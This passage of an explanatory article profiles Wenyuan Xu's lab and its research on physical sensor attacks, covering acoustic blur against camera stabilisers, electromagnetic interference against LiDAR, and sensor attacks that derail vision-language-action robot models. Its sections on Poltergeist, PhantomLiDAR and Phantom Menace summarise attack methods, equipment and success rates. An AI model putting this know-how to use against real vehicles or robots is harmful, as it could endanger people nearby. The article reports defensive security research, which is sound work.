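By then Xu had also worked on an attack that used a different kind of signal from the one the sensor measures. In WALNUT (2017), Timothy Trippel, Xu, Fu and two others used sound against accelerometers, which measure motion in phones, fitness trackers and airbag systems. According to Yan and colleagues, sound can corrupt an accelerometer's output if it is at the sensor's resonant frequency, which makes its tiny moving part vibrate most strongly. The amplifier, the filter and the sampling of the signal all contribute to the false reading.

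Researchers had mostly found such attacks one sensor at a time. *A Minimalist Approach to Formalizing Analog Sensor Security*, the 2020 paper that Xu wrote with Yongdae Kim and others, offers a common way to describe them. It models a sensor as a chain of components. Each has a transfer function, which gives its output for any input, and the attacker can add a signal at each stage. In a simplified microphone with a transducer f and an amplifier g, the output is

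g(f(x + n₁) + n₂)

where x is the real sound, n₁ is a sound that the attacker adds in the air, and n₂ is interference that the attacker induces in the wire. DolphinAttack uses n₁ and Ghost Talk uses n₂. Writing the attacks this way helps a designer see where a defence has to go. Shielding the wire reduces n₂ but does nothing about n₁, and a filter after the amplifier comes too late if the amplifier has already produced a false signal at normal frequencies.

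Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) developed a broader scheme in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), a paper for the NDSS conference of February 2026. All eight authors are at Zhejiang. Xu is listed last, which often indicates the senior researcher, and Ji is the corresponding author. In their scheme, a sensor has an "out-of-band" vulnerability when it responds to signals outside its intended use. They divide these vulnerabilities into two types, according to the signal. An out-of-range signal is of the right kind but too strong or at the wrong frequency, like the ultrasound in DolphinAttack. A cross-field signal is of a different kind, like the sound in WALNUT.

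They then trace how the attacker's energy becomes a voltage. They arrange seven forms of energy, including sound, light, heat and electricity, in a grid of possible conversions between them. An attack is possible if some path through the grid starts with a signal the attacker can send and ends in electricity. For example, other researchers had used a laser to send commands to a microphone. The light heats part of the microphone, the heat causes movement, and the microphone turns the movement into a voltage as it would with sound.

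This is useful because there are endless possible attack signals but far fewer paths. It also lets the team identify combinations of component and signal that look vulnerable but that nobody has attacked yet. For instance, they know that an overly strong signal can distort an amplifier's output, and they expect the same to happen in filters and analog-to-digital converters. Someone still has to test these predictions. The scheme doesn't seem to cover every way of deceiving a sensor. The fake echoes in the Tesla experiments arguably fall outside it, because a parking sensor is supposed to respond to pulses of that kind.

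Xiao and colleagues also concluded that a system can't fully make up for a vulnerable sensor by combining several sensors, continually correcting its own behaviour, or using AI to interpret the data. So the check that Smith recommended for Tesla, stopping when the sensors disagree, would make an attack harder but wouldn't rule it out.

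## How did the work reach AI systems, and what has she said about the risks?

DolphinAttack already involved an AI model, the speech recogniser that interpreted the silent command. But the recogniser correctly recognised words that were in the recording. From 2021, Xu's lab used false readings to make perception models (machine-learning models that interpret sensor data) misjudge what was in front of them. The lab started with cameras, then moved on to LiDAR and to robots controlled by a single AI model.

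### Poltergeist

Many cameras have a stabiliser, which measures shaking with an accelerometer and a gyroscope, then moves the lens or corrects the image to compensate. WALNUT had shown that sound can make an accelerometer report motion that isn't happening. *Poltergeist* (Ji, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) used this effect to attack the stabiliser. Sound disturbs the motion sensors, so the stabiliser compensates for shaking that isn't there and blurs a picture that would otherwise have been sharp.

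The amount of blur is fairly easy to calculate. If the gyroscope falsely reports a rotation of ω radians per second, a point r pixels from the centre of rotation smears across about

ω · T · r

pixels, where T is the exposure time. With a false rotation of 0.5 radians per second and an exposure of a fiftieth of a second, a point 500 pixels from the centre smears across 5 pixels. Each pixel then becomes an average of the pixels along that path, which changes the outlines and colours that an object detector depends on. In the team's early trials, a detector identified the same car as a bus, a bottle or a person, depending on the blur.

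The team assumed the attacker could see a detector's labels and confidence scores, but not its internal workings. The attacker could also study a camera of the same model. A program then searched for a blur that would make the detector miss an object, report one that wasn't there, or mislabel one.

They tested four general-purpose detectors (YOLO V3, V4 and V5, and Faster R-CNN) and the detector in Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. In simulation, they used 200 images from each of two collections of driving scenes. For the physical test, they mounted a Samsung S20 phone in an Audi as the camera, put a speaker about 10 centimetres from the phone, and drove around a city at 20 to 30 km/h. They recorded 1,800 images and ran them through Faster R-CNN.

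| Goal | Simulation, any useful mistake | Simulation, one chosen mistake (Faster R-CNN) | Moving car, one chosen mistake (Faster R-CNN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide an object | 100% | 100% | 98.3% |
| Create an object | 87.9% | 37.9–40.9% | 43.7% |
| Change a label | 95.1% | 20.5–30.6% | 43.1% |

The middle column is a fairer comparison with the real-world results than the first, and by that standard the physical attack did no worse than the simulation. The headline results, in the first and last columns, suggest that creating and relabelling objects worked only about half as well in the real world, but they measure different things. In the first column, creating an object succeeded if the detector reported any of six kinds of object that matter to a driver, such as a person or a stop sign, whereas on the road the team had to produce a particular object, such as a truck.

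This doesn't show that the simulation predicts road results well, because the physical test covered only four scenes and the results varied widely between them. Creating a bus at a crossroads worked in 75.7% of images, while creating a truck in a city lane worked in 17.1%. The 87.9% and 95.1% figures also match the averages for the four general-purpose detectors alone. Changing labels was harder on Apollo, with success rates of 67% to 73% even when any wrong label counted.

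A bigger gap is that the team never attacked a self-driving car's built-in camera. In a separate test, a 10-watt speaker could produce the required gyroscope error from 1.1 metres away, which is very close for an attack on a moving vehicle. Ji and colleagues wrote that it was "not clear what products today are at risk".

They suggested insulating the motion sensors from sound, filtering their signals better, or adding a microphone to detect an attack. A car could also compare its camera data with data from LiDAR or radar. They didn't test these defences.

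Several of the same researchers, including Xu, published another paper on the subject, *Adversarial Computer Vision via Acoustic Manipulation of Camera Sensors* (2024). *Giving AI a Headache* (2026) suggests that removing the stabiliser wouldn't solve the problem. Researchers used low-frequency sound to shake a webcam that had no dedicated stabiliser, which made a newer detector, YOLOv11, less accurate. They tested only one camera model.

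### LiDAR

Self-driving cars often carry LiDAR as well as cameras. LiDAR measures distance by timing reflections, as a parking sensor does, but it uses laser pulses instead of ultrasound. By measuring in many directions, it builds a cloud of points that a perception model uses to detect cars and people.

Earlier attacks on LiDAR mostly used lasers, which an attacker has to aim precisely. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) used electromagnetic interference instead. All six authors were at Zhejiang, with Xu as corresponding author, and they presented the paper at NDSS in 2025.

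Some of the interference affects the circuit that receives the reflections, much as in Ghost Talk. The team also found that interference can work through the LiDAR's safety features. A LiDAR monitors its temperature and motor so that a fault doesn't damage it or harm bystanders' eyes. If interference causes false readings from these monitors, the LiDAR can detect a fault that isn't there, and may then discard its points or switch off.

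The team tested five LiDARs from 30 centimetres away. They could remove points from all five, but erase the whole point cloud on only two. They could also switch off two older models, which stayed off until someone restarted them. They could insert more than 16,000 false points into one model, compared with about 3,000 in earlier laser attacks, or arrange false points in the shape of a pedestrian.

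The mildest attack shifted measured distances by up to 10 centimetres. In simulation, all five detection models tested still kept more than 92% of their normal accuracy. Models that combined LiDAR with a camera were generally less affected than those using LiDAR alone.

Hiding a car worked much better. In one road test, the attackers drove close to a car carrying a LiDAR and hid their own vehicle from its detector in 436 of 500 frames (87.2%). In another, they parked at the roadside while the other car turned, and hid their vehicle in 167 of 200 frames (83.5%). The target car moved at less than 10 km/h, and the attackers were within about 4 metres of it. The detector used only LiDAR, with no camera to check for false readings.

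The equipment for most of the tests cost more than $50,000, but a $168 set reproduced every effect except the false points on one LiDAR, so cost limits an attacker less than distance does. Jin and colleagues recommended better shielding and filters, tougher interference standards for LiDAR, and combining several sensors. They reported the flaws to the manufacturers' security teams. They had not tested the attack on a commercial self-driving car.

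### Robots that act on what they see

In a conventional self-driving car, a perception model passes its results to other software, which decides what to do. A vision-language-action model does both steps itself, turning camera images and written instructions into a robot's movements. If the instructions are spoken, a speech recogniser first turns them into text.

In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested four of these models against eight sensor attacks, six on cameras and two on microphones. Nine of the ten authors, including Xu and Ji, were at Zhejiang. The team first simulated the attacks, drawing on recordings and published descriptions of real ones, and measured how often each model completed its task. Then they attacked a real robot arm, equipped with two cameras and a microphone, whose task was to pick up a block and put it down elsewhere.

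The four models differed greatly in how well they resisted the attacks. OpenVLA failed almost completely in simulation under several of them, including a strong version of the blur from Poltergeist. pi0 resisted the attacks much better in simulation, but not on the real arm. The simulated figures below are averages over four sets of tasks, with each attack at its strongest setting.

| Attack on pi0's cameras | Tasks completed in simulation | Successful trials on the robot arm |
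|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 10 of 10 |
| Laser that blinds the camera | 53% | 0 of 10 |
| Projected false image | 91% | 1 of 10 |
| Interference that adds coloured stripes | 93% | 6 of 10 |
| Interference that joins parts of images wrongly | 76% | 0 of 10 |
| Laser that adds coloured stripes | 76% | 3 of 10 |
| Ultrasound that blurs the image | 61% | 1 of 10 |

Lu and colleagues described the physical and simulated results as strongly aligned. That is hard to accept for pi0, which completed 91% of simulated tasks despite a projected image but only one of ten trials on the physical arm. Even with so few trials, chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large. The physical task was also different, and the team had adapted the models to the arm with only an hour of data, which may have made them more fragile. Either way, a good result in this simulator provides little reassurance about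 a real robot.

When the team used microphone attacks to block the spoken instruction, models could often still complete a task if the scene made it obvious what to do. They mostly failed when the scene fit several instructions. When the team added a false command telling the robot not to move, OpenVLA-OFT, the model designed to follow instructions most closely, did worst. It completed at most 7% of tasks in any set and none of the ten trials on the arm. Pi0 completed nine of ten, apparently because it relied more on what it had learned about the scene.

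These attacks had physical consequences. The arm dropped objects, hit things, picked up the wrong object or moved erratically.

As a defence, the team retrained the models on a mixture of normal and attacked images. This helped OpenVLA most. Its success on one set of tasks rose from 0% to 66.6% under medium ultrasound blur, and fell by about 3 percentage points on normal images. But OpenVLA still completed almost none of those tasks when the attack joined parts of images wrongly. The team trained and tested the models on the same six kinds of camera attack, and reported only simulation results for the defence. The defence may not work as well against a new attack or on a real robot, and it wasn't designed to stop false voice commands.

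### Would a whole vehicle do anything differently?

Fooling a car's object detector doesn't necessarily cause a crash, because other sensors may still detect the object and the car's software may ignore a mistake that lasts only a moment.

The best independent evidence on this is *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025). The team, from the University of Michigan and Duke University, reviewed 121 papers on attacks and defences, including Poltergeist and PhantomLiDAR, and traced how an error would have to pass from a sensor through detection, tracking, prediction and planning before a vehicle braked or hit something. Of 59 attacks on object detection or on a vehicle's estimate of its own position, researchers had tested only 4 against a system that combines several sensors.

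So nobody can say how often these attacks would change a whole vehicle's behavior. The review describes the conditions an attack would need to succeed, but doesn't estimate how often it would. According to the review, Poltergeist would matter mainly if the car gave more weight to its camera than to its other sensors, and PhantomLiDAR if it gave more weight to its LiDAR.

An attack also has to last, because tracking software allows for occasional missed detections and hiding a car for a few frames may achieve nothing. Zhang, Luo and colleagues give their top rating for continuity only to attacks that succeed in at least 90% of frames. Poltergeist's hiding attack meets that threshold, at 98.3%, but its false objects fall well short, at 43.7%. PhantomLiDAR's road tests fall slightly short, as the detector still found the car in about one frame in eight while the attackers were following. Tracking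 software may also help the attacker by filling in the gaps between appearances of a false object.

Small errors can also grow in other ways. In an experiment on recorded driving data, the reviewers changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracking software discarded the car's history, and the system temporarily stopped predicting where the car would go. The reviewers simulated this error rather than causing it with a real sensor attack.

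The review gives good reason to doubt that a high success rate against a detector means a high rate of accidents. It is less useful for vehicles that run on one large model, because it left them out. Phantom Menace is closer to that case, and its attacks clearly changed what the machine did, but the machine was a robot arm handling a block. The Tesla tests remain the lab's clearest example of an effect on a whole car, but they jammed simple parking sensors rather than fooling a perception model.

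### Protecting generative AI

Xu has also worked on defences against harmful content from generative AI. SafeGen (2024) limits the explicit images that an image generator can make. It changes the generator itself, so it doesn't depend on recognising a bad request. Legilimens (2024) moderates language-model services using information that the model has already computed while processing the text.

Neither has much to do with sensors, and their results are weak evidence about current generative models, which have changed a great deal since 2024. The lab has also continued its sensor work, with PhantomLiDAR and Phantom Menace.

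### What Xu has said about the risks

Xu made her fullest public argument about sensor risk in *Risks of Trusting the Physics of Sensors* (Fu and Xu, 2018), a column she wrote with Kevin Fu for *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computing professionals. They warned that billions of sensors already in use had no built-in protection against deliberate physical manipulation. They thought engineers had probably designed most of them before anyone understood the danger.

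One of their examples, described in Bitdefender's *Physics-Based Attacks Manipulate Sensors in IoT Devices*, was a temperature sensor that reported −1,409°F in a 73°F room when exposed to electromagnetic waves. That reading is physically impossible because it is below absolute zero. Software could easily reject it, but would have more trouble with a false reading of 80°F. Fu and Xu wrote that the risks "bubble up into the software layer".

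Slashdot's *Researchers Warn of Physics-Based Attacks On Sensors* reported their call for a "return to classic engineering approaches". They wanted engineers to design systems that can tolerate an untrustworthy component, and sensors that let software check their output for signs of manipulation. They also wanted computing students to learn more about the physics of the machines they program. Xu gave a talk on a similar theme that year, *Analogy Cyber Security: From 0101 to Mixed Signals* (2018).

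The column distinguished two kinds of attack, which partly answers the objection that such attacks are hard to carry out outside a laboratory. Advanced attacks need special transmitters and some knowledge of physics, but opportunistic ones need no special equipment. For example, an attacker could trick someone into playing a music video on a phone, and the sound from the phone's own speaker could disturb its accelerometer. This answer is good for phones but much less convincing for cars, because the lab's later attacks on cameras and LiDAR still needed equipment within a few metres of the target.

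In her comments to Forbes about the Tesla, Xu accepted part of the objection by stressing the motivation and money an attacker would need. The $168 equipment in PhantomLiDAR weakens the point about money today, but attackers still have to get close. The Poltergeist paper, which she co-authored, gives another reason to do the research anyway, which is to find weaknesses early enough for the designers of future vehicles to avoid them. That seems right to me as engineering, since changing a design is much cheaper than replacing sensors in cars people already own.

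All of these statements are about sensors and the people who might attack them. Xu doesn't say in them, or on her research page, what she thinks about AI alignment, catastrophic risk from AI or government regulation of AI. Her papers on fooling AI models are not evidence of a view on any of these subjects.
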